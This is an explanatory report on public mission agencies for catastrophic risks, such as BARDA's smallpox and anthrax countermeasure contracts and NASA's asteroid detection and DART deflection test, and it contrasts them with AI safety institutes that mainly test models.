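# Mission agencies for catastrophic risks, and why AI safety has none

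## What is a mission agency, and how does it differ from a research funder or a testing body?

A mission agency is a public body with a defined threat to reduce and its own budget to develop, buy or deploy the means of reducing it. Governments use such agencies against dangers that are unlikely in any given year but would be disastrous, such as a smallpox attack or an asteroid impact. Officials in several countries now have similar worries about advanced AI, but the AI safety institutes they have set up mostly test models and have little money to commission or buy anything.

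Three American agencies fit the description. Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) in 2006 within the Department of Health and Human Services. It pays companies to develop drugs, vaccines, tests and devices against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. Officials call these products medical countermeasures, and the government stockpiles some for emergencies. The Planetary Defense Coordination Office, a small office at NASA headquarters, looks for asteroids and comets that could strike the Earth and supports work on deflecting them. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), part of the Defense Department, works against weapons of mass destruction. Its staff fund research and also go into the field to help secure or destroy weapons and materials.

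An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American one, in the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed CAISI in June 2025 and has been called CAISSI since 2026.

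### What each kind of body can decide and pay for

A research funder chooses among proposals from researchers and receives papers in return. The standard American example is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research. Sampat recounts in *Taking Stock* that Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the NIH grants program after the Second World War, promised scientists that a grant implied no federal control, supervision or direction of their projects. Panels of outside scientists still score applications for merit before advisory councils decide.

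The practical use of this research is mostly indirect. Sampat cites a finding that only 8 percent of NIH grants lead directly to a patent, while 31 percent produce an article that a private company's patent later cites. Another study in the same review estimated that an extra $10 million of NIH money leads to about 2.3 more private patents, roughly half of them for diseases outside the funding institute's main area. Nobody could have planned much of this benefit, which is a decent argument for letting scientists choose what to study, but the same unpredictability means this kind of funding may not suit someone who needs a particular product by a particular date.

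A testing body measures products that other people make. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, for instance, tests face-recognition software that developers submit and publishes the error rates. Testers can find a fault and describe it exactly, but fixing it is up to the maker. A regulator with its own testers may be able to keep a bad product off the market, but it has no budget for ordering a better one.

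A mission agency sets a requirement, commissions the work, buys the result and sometimes uses it itself. The Committee on Medical Research, which operated in the United States during the Second World War, was close to a pure example. According to Sampat, the committee set its priorities with the military and paid for whatever a problem needed, from some fundamental research through clinical trials to manufacturing and distribution. Its work led to mass-produced penicillin, blood substitutes and malaria treatments. After the war, the NIH took over the committee's 46 remaining contracts and used them to start a grants program that ran on nearly the opposite principle.

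The NIH had difficulty changing back. By the 1950s several of its institutes were using contracts for directed programs, including one on cancer chemotherapy. A government review in 1965 judged this work considerably more uneven than work funded by ordinary grants, and another in 1966 found that the NIH lacked effective managers for it. So to become a mission agency, a funder needs staff who know what to order and how to supervise the people making it, as well as the legal power to sign contracts.

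### The scholarly definition and its unclear edges

Scholars of innovation have used similar language since the 1980s. The OECD traces it to a 1987 work by Ergas, who contrasted "mission-oriented" technology policy, which seeks radical innovations for clearly stated national goals, with "diffusion-oriented" policy, which spreads technical ability through industry. Mazzucato's *Mission-oriented innovation policies* defines mission-oriented policies as systemic public policies that draw on frontier knowledge to reach specific goals. Mazzucato adds that a mission needs to be defined fairly precisely, because this allows for intermediate goals and accountability and leaves less room for vested interests to take over.

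Neither definition specifies who uses the result, which is important for an agency that buys things. Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, treat this question as central. They point out that in the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, the government agency that paid for the technology also used it, and the program ended once it reached its technical goal. Defense research mostly has the same structure. Publicly funded farm research does not, because farmers decide whether to adopt the results. Foray and colleagues argue that most current social challenges, including climate change, depend on many private parties who may have paid for little of the research and will decide for themselves whether to deploy the results. They therefore think Manhattan and Apollo are the wrong models for new programs to address these challenges. A mission agency has an easier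 job when the government can act on its own authority, as it can when stockpiling a vaccine or launching a spacecraft, than when companies must first agree to use what the agency has developed.

Analysts use the label "mission agency" but disagree about which bodies it covers. Mazzucato lists the NIH as a classic mission-oriented agency, alongside NASA and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for breakthrough technology. *How Federal Science Agencies Innovate in the Public Interest*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the National Cancer Institute, a part of the NIH, in the same class. On the narrower definition used here, both the NIH and the institute are mainly research funders. *Mission-oriented biomedical research at the NIH* (Sampat, 2012) documents tensions between the agency's health mission and its science mission, roughly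 as one would expect of a body that is partly a mission agency and partly a research funder. DARPA is harder to classify. Its program managers set technical goals and hire people to reach them, but other parts of the military usually buy and field the product. In 2003 the National Research Council proposed a DARPA-like authority for the NIH, outside the normal review system, arguing that risky proposals fared badly with reviewers.

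The three threat-reduction bodies each have a named threat and money for reducing it, but they too differ from one another. DTRA is its own agency within the Defense Department, while the NASA office is a program office within a larger agency with many other purposes. Strictly speaking, BARDA does not choose its own requirements. A coordinating group of health and security officials decides which countermeasures the country needs, then turns to BARDA to develop them, according to *Why BARDA Deserves More Funding* (2022), a brief from the think tank Institute for Progress.

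### Why markets undersupply protection against rare catastrophes

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and people who don't pay can't be excluded. Deflecting an asteroid is one of the purest examples. It protects everyone in the asteroid's path, including people who refused to contribute, so each person has a reason to let others pay.

Suppose a disaster has one chance in a thousand of happening in any year and would cost society $1 trillion, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. A program that halves the odds saves $500 million a year on average and is well worth $100 million. But a company that would bear a thousandth of the damage gains only $500,000 a year from the program, so it will not spend $100 million on it.

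Drugs and vaccines are not strictly public goods, since a seller can turn away a customer who will not pay, but demand for some of them is a problem. Hospitals have little reason to buy a smallpox drug while nobody has smallpox, yet in an attack they would want it immediately, and developing one takes years. That leaves a government as the only large buyer. If officials lose interest or drive down the price after a company has spent money on development, the company has no other large buyer to turn to. A sensible company will foresee this and decide not to develop the drug. The smallpox virus is still stored in American and Russian freezers, and the disease kills about a third of the people it infects. IFP credits BARDA with leading the advanced development of two smallpox antivirals and one vaccine through regulatory approval, and says in its brief that this work would not otherwise have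 been done commercially.

Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, makes a related argument about AI. Companies have good commercial reasons to fix failures that their customers notice, such as a chatbot that gives bad service, but weaker reasons to pay for costly basic research into why models develop unexpected abilities. Protection against theft by foreign states may take years of work with no clear buyer, and it may be unclear which firm is liable when something goes wrong among many interacting AI agents. This is plausible, but the memo does not measure how much companies underinvest. AI companies also have customers today, while the makers of smallpox drugs mostly do not, so the market failure is probably less complete in AI.

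### Grants, contracts, other transactions and prizes

American law distinguishes grants from contracts by their main purpose. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, an agency uses a grant when its main purpose is to support a public purpose authorized by law and it does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. If it does, it uses a cooperative agreement. It uses a procurement contract when its main purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use. In practice, a grantee who does the research honestly has usually met its obligations even if it finds nothing useful, whereas a contractor normally owes the government a product or a service.

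Somebody must then describe that product. Foray and colleagues summarize a study in which Edquist and Zabala-Iturriagagoitia examined six public purchases and concluded that procurement tends to work better when the buyer specifies what a product must do and leaves the technical design open. Writing such a specification, however, takes a deep understanding of the technology and of the place where people will use it. A contract can also split the price into milestone payments, which fall due when the contractor reaches an agreed stage, such as the end of a safety trial.

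An "other transaction" is a federal agreement exempt from most procurement rules. NASA received the power to make them in 1958, and Congress later extended it to other agencies, including the departments of Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services, according to *Army Contracting for Water Development Research Projects*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The report describes a small one in which the Army Corps of Engineers agreed to pay an engineering firm a fixed price of about $2.6 million to design a large test channel for lock gates and similar structures, with design documents due for review at set intervals.

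Such agreements appeal to companies that do not normally work for the government and do not want to build a special accounting system to do so. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that the Defense Department's commitments under them grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. The flexibility can make it harder for officials to see what the work costs. Of 18 weapon systems that GAO examined, ten were due to return to standard contracts for production, and officials gave better insight into costs as one reason. GAO also found that the department had no systematic record of which prototypes had led to standard production contracts, so the growth in spending is poor evidence that the agreements work.

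A prize goes to whoever first, or best, solves a problem the sponsor has defined in advance, and entrants bear the cost of failed attempts. Prizes can attract people who would never bid for a government contract, and may spare the sponsor much of the work of monitoring them.

Push funding pays for work in advance, for example through a grant or a development contract. Pull funding is promised for a specified result and paid only on delivery. Examples are prizes and advance market commitments, which are binding promises to buy, or subsidize purchases of, a product that meets a set specification. Milestone payments combine features of both. IFP notes that BARDA has legal authority to use prizes, milestone payments and advance market commitments. Kraprayoon would match the instrument to the maturity of the technology, with quick grants for fundamental questions and purchase commitments only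 where someone can state a clear technical milestone.

### From a budget request to money spent

An agency's "budget" can mean several different sums. The president sends Congress a request, which Congress can change, including by adding programs the president didn't request. An authorization act sets up a program and may set a ceiling on its funding, but for most programs discussed here it provides no money. The money comes from an appropriation, which gives an agency budget authority, the legal power to commit funds. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) calls each binding commitment, such as a signed contract, an obligation, and the eventual payment an outlay. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* notes that outlays in one year may settle obligations from earlier years.

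Suppose the president requests $100 million for a new office. An authorization act permits up to $150 million, but the office can't spend any of it until Congress appropriates the money. Congress appropriates $60 million. By the end of the year, officials have signed contracts worth $55 million, and the Treasury has paid out $20 million of that, because contractors bill as they work. A newspaper could report any of these five figures as the office's budget. The appropriation is usually the best one for comparing what agencies can commission in a given year.

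The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. Since 1977, Congress has enacted every regular appropriations bill by October 1 for only three fiscal years, according to the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026). In the other years, agencies have usually started under a stopgap law, which typically funds them at about the previous year's level. This is little help to a new program, which has no previous funding to continue. Congress can also cancel funding it has already approved, and in 2025 it rescinded $9.4 billion at the president's request.

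In an emergency, Congress can instead add money through a supplemental appropriation, as it did with $7.65 billion for the 2009 swine flu pandemic. IFP considers these bursts an inefficient way to fund medical countermeasures, because new drugs and vaccines need years of steady funding and companies struggle to build a business around a customer whose money comes and goes with each outbreak.

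## How does BARDA get medicines made that have almost no commercial market?

BARDA pays companies to take a promising drug or vaccine through the last and most expensive stages of development. It also runs Project BioShield, a fund for buying the finished products, so that a company that succeeds has a customer. Several other agencies have to act before and after BARDA does. The smallpox drug TPOXX, which regulators approved in 2018, illustrates this process.

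### One smallpox drug, from threat finding to approval

The process starts at the Department of Homeland Security, where analysts assess whether a particular biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent could harm enough Americans to affect national security. A positive finding is called a material threat determination, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can't spend BioShield money on a countermeasure without one. The determination doesn't rank the threats or require anyone to buy anything, as GAO explained in *Project Bioshield* (2007). The early list included smallpox, anthrax, plague and Ebola. The list now has 17 threats, according to ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee*, the fiscal 2027 budget document of the HHS division that contains BARDA.

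The coordinating group that sets BARDA's requirements then decides which products to seek and how much of each. The government already had smallpox vaccine, but a vaccine only helps people who receive it before exposure or very soon after, and routine vaccination in the United States ended in the early 1970s. Officials therefore also wanted two antiviral drugs for people who were already sick. They estimated that an attack could leave at least 1.7 million people in need of treatment, according to HHS's *BARDA supports first Project BioShield contract for smallpox drug* (2011). The government ordered exactly 1.7 million courses, but the announcement gives no basis for the estimate.

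The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH, and the Defense Department had paid for the early research on TPOXX, then called ST-246. With the World Health Organization's approval, researchers had shown that the drug worked against the live smallpox virus. NIAID's responsibility ends at about this point, because it funds early development but has no duty to turn the results into marketable products.

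BARDA took over on May 13, 2011, with a five-year, $433 million contract for SIGA Technologies, a New York company. The money covered the 1.7 million courses and the work still needed for approval. SIGA had to learn to manufacture the drug on a large scale, run a safety study in healthy volunteers, test the drug in animals and develop a version for children. That comes to about $255 a course, including development. By July 2018 the contract had grown to $472 million, and SIGA had delivered 2 million courses to the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's emergency store of medicines, according to a company announcement in Pipeline Review.

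SIGA made these deliveries before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug. The law allows such purchases if the data reasonably support the conclusion that the product will qualify for approval within ten years. In an emergency, the HHS secretary can also authorize the use of an unapproved product if it may reasonably be expected to work, its benefits outweigh its risks, and no adequate approved alternative exists.

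Approval was difficult because nobody has smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980. Infecting volunteers with so deadly a virus would be unethical. The FDA's Animal Rule lets it accept well-controlled animal studies as evidence that a drug works when human trials would be unethical or impossible. Researchers gave TPOXX to monkeys with monkeypox and rabbits with rabbitpox, because both viruses are close relatives of smallpox. More of the treated animals survived than of those on a placebo. The rule still requires safety testing in people, which SIGA did in 359 healthy volunteers, as the FDA (2018) reported when it approved the drug on July 13. Doctors still don't know how well TPOXX would work in a person with smallpox, and they are unlikely to find out unless there is an outbreak.

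SIGA had reasons to finish the application even though it had already delivered the drug. The company said approval entitled it to a further $50 million under the BARDA contract (Faulkner, *Siga wins FDA nod for oral smallpox treatment*, 2018). SIGA also received a priority review voucher, which entitles the holder to a faster FDA review of a future product. This was the first voucher the FDA had awarded for a countermeasure against a material threat.

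The government kept buying the drug because medicines expire. In September 2018 BARDA signed another contract with SIGA, worth about $629 million, for 1.7 million more courses and the development of an intravenous form, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Siga signs $629m contract with BARDA for smallpox drug stockpiling* (2018). SIGA says on its *Who We Are* page that this contract is mainly for maintaining the stockpile and will reach its full value only if the government exercises every option.

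Replacing expired stock can be expensive. In 2007, GAO calculated that anthrax vaccine costing about $123 million would expire in the stockpile in 2008 alone. It recommended sharing the stock with the military, which vaccinates troops and could use the doses before they expired. HHS agreed in principle but thought sharing would save at most $25 million a year, while GAO estimated more than $100 million.

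### Project BioShield as Congress first designed it

When SIGA signed its contract in 2011, the system was seven years old and Congress had already rebuilt it once. It was a response to the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001, when letters containing spores made 22 people ill and killed five. Drug companies blamed the shortage of countermeasures on the lack of a market. President Bush proposed Project BioShield in his 2003 State of the Union address, and Congress passed the Project BioShield Act in July 2004.

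Congress had already set aside $5.593 billion to buy countermeasures over ten years, so the program did not need a new appropriation each year. A company deciding in 2004 whether to develop a drug could see that the government had money to buy it as late as 2013.

HHS could sign a purchase contract up to eight years before it expected the product to be licensed. The contract fixed the quantity and the price, and the government paid nothing until the company delivered a product that met the requirements. If the company missed its deadline, HHS could cancel and owe nothing. This was almost entirely pull funding. GAO pointed out that the contract protected a company against market risk, the chance that nobody would buy a successful product. The company still carried the development risk, the chance that the product would fail.

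### The VaxGen contract

The first BioShield contract went to VaxGen, a small American biotechnology company. On November 4, 2004, HHS agreed to pay it $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, enough for 25 million people at three doses each. VaxGen had to deliver the first 25 million doses within two years.

A new anthrax vaccine was worth developing because the licensed one, BioThrax, required six doses over 18 months and then a booster every year. Defense Department researchers had found in the 1980s that a purified anthrax protein could protect animals with fewer doses. In 2002 and 2003 NIAID gave VaxGen and the British firm Avecia contracts to develop a vaccine of this kind, using two companies so that one failure would not end the effort. It reimbursed their costs, which makes sense when nobody can predict what the work will cost.

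HHS then ordered the vaccine from VaxGen long before this work was finished. VaxGen was at least a year away from completing the phase 2 trials meant to determine the dose. It was also still testing whether the vaccine remained stable in storage, as a stockpiled vaccine must. One HHS official told GAO that the chance of success had seemed to be 80 to 90 percent at the time, while VaxGen said it had put the chance at 10 to 15 percent. Industry experts told GAO that a vaccine at this stage is generally five to eight years from completion and has about a 30 percent chance of succeeding. VaxGen still signed the contract, and its officials said they had counted on HHS to be flexible about the deadlines.

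Because the price was fixed, VaxGen had to pay for any additional development from its own funds or from investors, and the government would pay only on delivery. The company never had more than 120 employees, and its chief scientific officer left during the trials. NIAID cancelled several later milestones in its development contract to free money for earlier ones that VaxGen was struggling to meet. As a result, the company lost support for some of the work it needed to do before delivery.

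The requirements were also unclear. In June 2005, seven months after HHS awarded the contract, the FDA published draft guidance on the evidence it would want before allowing emergency use of an unapproved product. NIAID officials had assumed that a BioShield product needed to be about 30 percent of the way to a license. They read the new guidance as calling for 85 to 90 percent. VaxGen did not ask the FDA what data it would need until December 2005, and the FDA replied the following month. By then HHS had begun buying BioThrax, the licensed vaccine, as a stopgap, and the FDA told VaxGen that officials would use its vaccine only after they had used up BioThrax.

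In May 2006 HHS gave VaxGen two more years to begin deliveries. On November 3 the FDA put VaxGen's next trial on hold because the company's data did not show that the vaccine would be stable enough. VaxGen missed a December 18 deadline for starting the trial, and HHS cancelled the contract the next day, according to CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006). The contract was worth $879 million, but VaxGen kept only about $2 million, which it had spent on security upgrades that HHS required, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014).

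GAO concluded that HHS had bought too early, that VaxGen had taken an unrealistic risk, and that the agencies had failed to settle their requirements at the start. HHS disagreed strongly. It replied that Congress had meant BioShield to support unfinished products, that its inspector general had found the award consistent with the law, and that the threat was urgent enough to justify the risk. It added that VaxGen had submitted plans projecting success and that the company was responsible for keeping in touch with the FDA. GAO answered that HHS had been able to examine the risks for three years since the attacks.

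GAO has the stronger argument about timing, since NIAID officials also thought it was too early for a BioShield purchase. HHS is right that any program that orders unfinished products will have some failures. Paying only on delivery limited the government's loss on the purchase contract to about $2 million, though NIAID had also spent money on development. But after two years the country still had no new vaccine, and other biotechnology companies had begun to doubt whether the government could say clearly what it wanted.

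### How the 2006 law shared the risk of failure

On the day HHS cancelled the contract, President Bush signed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which created BARDA. BARDA's job was to support late-stage development, manufacturing and purchase, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024).

The earlier system left a gap in funding for late-stage development. NIAID paid for early research and BioShield paid for delivered products, but a company needed a great deal of money to get from one to the other. According to FDA figures cited by GAO, developing a new vaccine may take 15 years and cost between $500 million and $1.2 billion. The law allowed BARDA to pay for this work directly through development contracts. It also allowed companies with BioShield contracts to receive up to half of a contract's total value before delivery,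 as they reached agreed milestones.

A made-up example shows why the timing of payment is so important. Suppose a drug costs $200 million to develop and has a 30 percent chance of working. The government promises $600 million on delivery, and manufacturing would cost $100 million. A company that succeeds makes $300 million, and one that fails loses $200 million. Its average result is

0.3 × $300 million − 0.7 × $200 million = −$50 million,

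so a sensible company would decline.

Now suppose that the government pays $150 million of the same $600 million at milestones during development, and that the company reaches these milestones even if the drug fails later. Success still brings $300 million, but failure now costs the company only $50 million. The average result becomes

0.3 × $300 million − 0.7 × $50 million = $55 million,

and the project is worth attempting. The government pays no more for a drug that works, but it now loses $150 million on each one that doesn't. Officials therefore have to choose milestones that say something about whether the drug will work, and they need enough expertise to stop paying when a project is going badly.

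BARDA usually gives an immature product a development contract first. If the product does well, it moves to BioShield, which can pay for the last studies, the FDA application and the initial stock. A 2013 law made explicit that BioShield purchase contracts could include development costs, and it let HHS sign these contracts as early as ten years before expected delivery. Congress renewed the framework again in 2019. Many provisions expired in 2023 or earlier, but most of these only authorized funding, and Congress has continued to appropriate money for several of the programs.

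Congress paid for much of the new development work with money it had reserved for purchases. According to CRS, HHS committed about $3.309 billion of the original $5.593 billion purchase fund to countermeasures. Congress moved almost a third of the fund, $1.825 billion, to BARDA for development. It also moved $304 million to NIAID for basic research and $137 million to preparations for pandemic influenza, and cancelled the remaining $25 million.

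This was a reasonable response to the VaxGen failure, but it made the guaranteed market smaller than the one Congress had announced in 2004. The ten-year reserve then ran out, and BioShield has depended on new appropriations since. The first, for fiscal year 2014, was $255 million, compared with the average of $560 million a year that Congress had authorized.

### What the program has bought

By 2014 HHS had awarded BioShield contracts for 12 products, including VaxGen's. The seven largest purchases accounted for nearly all the money.

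| Product | Threat | Doses ordered | Money committed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| BioThrax vaccine | Anthrax | 28.8 million | $700 million |
| MVA vaccine | Smallpox | 24 million | $652 million |
| Raxibacumab, an antibody treatment | Anthrax | 125,000 | $530 million |
| Botulinum antitoxin | Botulism | 200,000 | $476 million |
| TPOXX | Smallpox | 1.7 million | $433 million |
| Anthrax immune globulin, another antibody treatment | Anthrax | 20,000, half as unfinished material | $224 million |
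| Neupogen, a blood cell growth factor | Radiation sickness | 541,000 | $157 million |

BioThrax, which Emergent BioSolutions was already making for the military, cost about $24 a dose, while raxibacumab cost more than $4,200. Countermeasures for anthrax and smallpox accounted for about three-quarters of the money. CRS noted that the government still had no countermeasure for many of the agents on its list of material threats, including several that cause hemorrhagic fevers.

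The range of products has since widened. ASPR reports that BARDA has invested in 39 products through BioShield since 2007, including Ebola vaccines and treatments, new antibiotics and products for burns. It is unclear how many have reached the stockpile or a reserve that the manufacturer keeps for the government, because the budget document gives the number as 27 in one place and 34 in another without explaining the difference.

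ASPR also credits BARDA funding with supporting 109 FDA approvals, licenses and clearances as of January 2026. Ten of them came in fiscal year 2025, against a target of four. The total covers pandemic influenza and emerging diseases as well as deliberate attacks, and it includes diagnostic tests and new uses for existing products. Some of the approvals also depended on emergency appropriations. BARDA's contribution varied by product, so some of the 109 might exist without it.

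These figures count products, and a product can be approved and stockpiled without anyone knowing how much it reduces the danger. That is hard to measure when the danger is a smallpox attack that has never happened. In recent emergencies, health officials have used two vaccines and six treatments that BioShield funded, including smallpox vaccines and antivirals against mpox (formerly called monkeypox). This shows that the products were available when officials wanted them, but finding out how well they worked requires separate trials.

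### Operation Warp Speed and the role of emergency money

BARDA is best known for its part in Operation Warp Speed, the program that HHS and the Defense Department ran in 2020 to produce COVID-19 vaccines. Officials backed several vaccines at once, built on different technologies, and ordered doses and paid for manufacturing while the trials were still running.

Backing several candidates protects against the kind of failure VaxGen had. If each vaccine has a 30 percent chance of success, two give a 51 percent chance that at least one will work, and six give 88 percent. These figures assume that the failures are independent, which is too optimistic when every vaccine targets the same virus, but the advantage is still large. Early manufacturing saves time because a company with doses already in storage can ship them as soon as the FDA allows it. If the trial fails, the government has paid for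 doses that it must throw away, but that loss is small compared with a few more months of a pandemic.

IFP describes BARDA as the main link between the government and industry in the development of Moderna's vaccine. IFP puts the total cost of Operation Warp Speed at $18 billion and notes that the program delivered a safe and effective vaccine in less than a year.

Warp Speed is weak evidence that BARDA can solve the problem of a missing market. Any competent office might well have succeeded with $18 billion, which was about 24 times the $745 million that IFP says was available for advanced development in fiscal year 2022. IFP also attributes the speed to 15 years of earlier research on coronavirus vaccines. Companies knew that there would be billions of potential customers, and the virus was spreading so widely that ordinary human trials could quickly show whether a vaccine worked. Smallpox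 drugs have neither advantage, so the smallpox drug TPOXX is better evidence, even though it took seven years to get from the BARDA contract to approval.

But money and urgency were not enough in 2004. HHS had a $5.6 billion reserve and strong political support, yet it spent two years on a contract with one small company that could not deliver. By 2020 BARDA had more than a decade of experience with development contracts, the legal powers to sign them, and working relationships with manufacturers. A new office would have had to build all this during the pandemic. The emergency money probably explains the scale of Warp Speed, and the standing agency probably saved some time, but nobody can say how much. IFP praised the agency's role while arguing for a larger BARDA budget.

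IFP concludes that the government should do more of the work before the next pandemic. It cites a White House estimate that prototype vaccines for all 26 families of viruses known to cause human disease would cost just over $24 billion, about 23 times BARDA's development appropriation for fiscal year 2026. In 2025, HHS cancelled a group of BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna makes.

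## How does a small NASA office defend against asteroids?

The Planetary Defense Coordination Office mostly needs information about where asteroids are going, and it can get this by paying universities and NASA's own research centers, whereas BARDA has to persuade companies to make products that almost nobody else will buy. The office's handful of staff, most of them part-time, fund telescopes, orbit calculations, a new space telescope and deflection tests. Other organizations do nearly all of the technical work. NASA created the office in January 2016 out of an existing search program and kept it inside the Planetary Science Division, according to JPL's *NASA Office to Coordinate Asteroid Detection, Hazard Mitigation* (2016).

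Even a small asteroid can do a lot of damage. In 2013, one about 18 meters wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. Another, 2020 LD, passed closer than the Moon in June 2020, and astronomers discovered it only afterward. It was between 50 and 200 meters wide, and an impact could have flattened buildings more than 20 kilometers away. Both cases come from the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), the most detailed public audit of the office.

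### From a moving dot to a warning

The office pays survey teams to photograph the sky repeatedly and look for points of light that move against the stars. The University of Arizona runs the Catalina Sky Survey, and the University of Hawaii runs two others, Pan-STARRS and the Asteroid Terrestrial-impact Last Alert System (ATLAS). ATLAS telescopes in Hawaii, Chile and South Africa scan the entire dark sky every 24 hours.

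Observers around the world send their measurements to the Minor Planet Center, which the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory hosts and NASA pays for. The center's staff confirm discoveries, calculate a first orbit and publish the data. The Center for Near-Earth Object Studies at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California then calculates a more precise orbit and checks whether the object could hit Earth over the next century.

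An orbit based on a few nights of observations is uncertain, so the JPL center works with a long, thin region of places where the asteroid might be on a given date. The impact probability is roughly the share of these positions where the asteroid would hit the Earth. Suppose the region is a million kilometers long, the Earth lies inside it, and every position is equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometers wide, so the probability is about 1.3 percent. If new observations shrink the region to 400,000 kilometers and the Earth is still inside, the probability rises to about 3.2 percent, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. If the region then shrinks until the Earth is outside it, the probability falls to almost zero. So it is normal for the probability to climb for several weeks and then collapse, though this can be alarming.

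Other telescopes supply the extra observations. When an asteroid comes close enough, the Goldstone radar in California can greatly improve the estimate of its orbit within minutes. A team at NASA's Ames Research Center estimates how much damage an impact would cause.

If an asteroid more than 10 meters wide has at least a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth, the office must prepare a notification. Senior NASA officials send it to the White House, Congress and other agencies. NASA also coordinates the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories, space agencies and individual astronomers from about 30 countries, which notifies the United Nations. A separate group of space agencies, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, would recommend what to do in space. On the ground, the Federal Emergency Management Agency would help coordinate the American response. It has held five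 practice exercises with NASA since 2013.

### The alarm over asteroid 2024 YR4

The network sent its first formal warning in 2025. In late 2024, the ATLAS station in Chile discovered an asteroid about 60 meters wide, now called 2024 YR4, and JPL's monitoring system found that it might hit the Earth on December 22, 2032. The probability passed 1 percent on January 27, 2025, and the network notified the UN's space office two days later, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). Parolari's *Un asteroide de 60 metros volverá a acercarse en 2032* (2026) reports that the probability later exceeded 3 percent. By the end of February, further observations had reduced the probability of an impact in the next century to a negligible level.

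There was still a 4.3 percent chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon on the same date. An impact would not have endangered people on Earth, but the debris could have affected satellites and astronauts. The asteroid had faded from view in spring 2025, and most astronomers assumed they would not see it again until 2028, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. One team worked out that the James Webb Space Telescope might just be able to detect it on two occasions in February 2026.

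The attempt succeeded. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Burdanov and colleagues, 2026) describes the detection as the faintest of a near-Earth object so far. The new data cut the uncertainty about the lunar encounter by a factor of more than 30. NASA (2026) has ruled out a lunar impact in 2032 and now expects the asteroid to pass about 21,200 kilometers above the Moon's surface.

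This is good evidence that the warning system can find a threat, warn governments and then correct itself. The timing also exposed a weakness, because if the chance of hitting the Earth had still been 3 percent when the asteroid faded, governments might have had to wait until 2028 for a better answer. That would have left only about four years to launch a deflection mission. Webb would have shortened the wait, but NASA built it for astronomy, and nobody had planned the office's work around it. The alarm ended before any government had to decide whether to pay for a deflection.

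### DART as an experiment

NASA has tested one method of deflecting an asteroid, called kinetic impact, in which a spacecraft crashes into the asteroid to change its course. The only test was the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built and operated the spacecraft for NASA, and the mission cost about $325 million. Engineers have also proposed pulling an asteroid with the gravity of a nearby spacecraft, pushing it with a beam of ions or setting off a nuclear explosion, but NASA has not demonstrated any of these.

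The target was Dimorphos, which is roughly 150 meters wide and orbits a larger asteroid called Didymos. The pair posed no threat to Earth. Astronomers chose it partly because they could measure the result from the ground, without a second spacecraft. As Dimorphos orbits, the two asteroids cast shadows on each other and their combined light dims slightly. Astronomers time these dips to work out how long each orbit takes. *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (Thomas, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) reports that an orbit took 11.92148 hours before the impact, with an uncertainty of about half a second.

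NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds in Dimorphos's orbital period. Researchers expected about seven minutes if the spacecraft transferred only its own momentum to the asteroid. They knew that debris flying back out of the crater would give Dimorphos an extra push. In their simulations, the total change could exceed 40 minutes, depending on what Dimorphos was made of.

DART hit Dimorphos head-on on September 26, 2022. The collision slowed the asteroid, so it dropped into a smaller orbit that takes less time to complete. About 12 hours later, radar gave a first estimate that the orbit was 36 minutes shorter, give or take 15. Telescopes then timed the dips in brightness until October 10. Two separate analyses both found a change of 33.0 minutes, give or take one minute. Later observations refined this to 33.24 minutes, according to *A change of the rotation period of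 asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026).

The measured change was about 27 times the threshold, but the threshold was so low that almost any direct hit would have passed it. Comparing the change with the seven-minute prediction is more informative about the physics. The change was nearly five times as large as predicted, so the debris probably supplied most of the push. Thomas and colleagues say that a proof of concept also required showing that a spacecraft could hit such a small target at high speed, which DART did.

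The same spacecraft's effect on a different asteroid is harder to predict, because the extra push depends on the target's strength and structure, which astronomers often can't determine from Earth. The European Space Agency's Hera probe has now reached Dimorphos to examine the damage (ESA, 2026, *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact*). DART flattened one face of Dimorphos into a crater that extends across the asteroid's entire width (Lea, 2026, *Hera spacecraft gets 1st up-close look at stadium-sized hole punched in asteroid*). Such a large crater suggests that Dimorphos is loosely held together, and a more solid asteroid might throw off less debris and move less.

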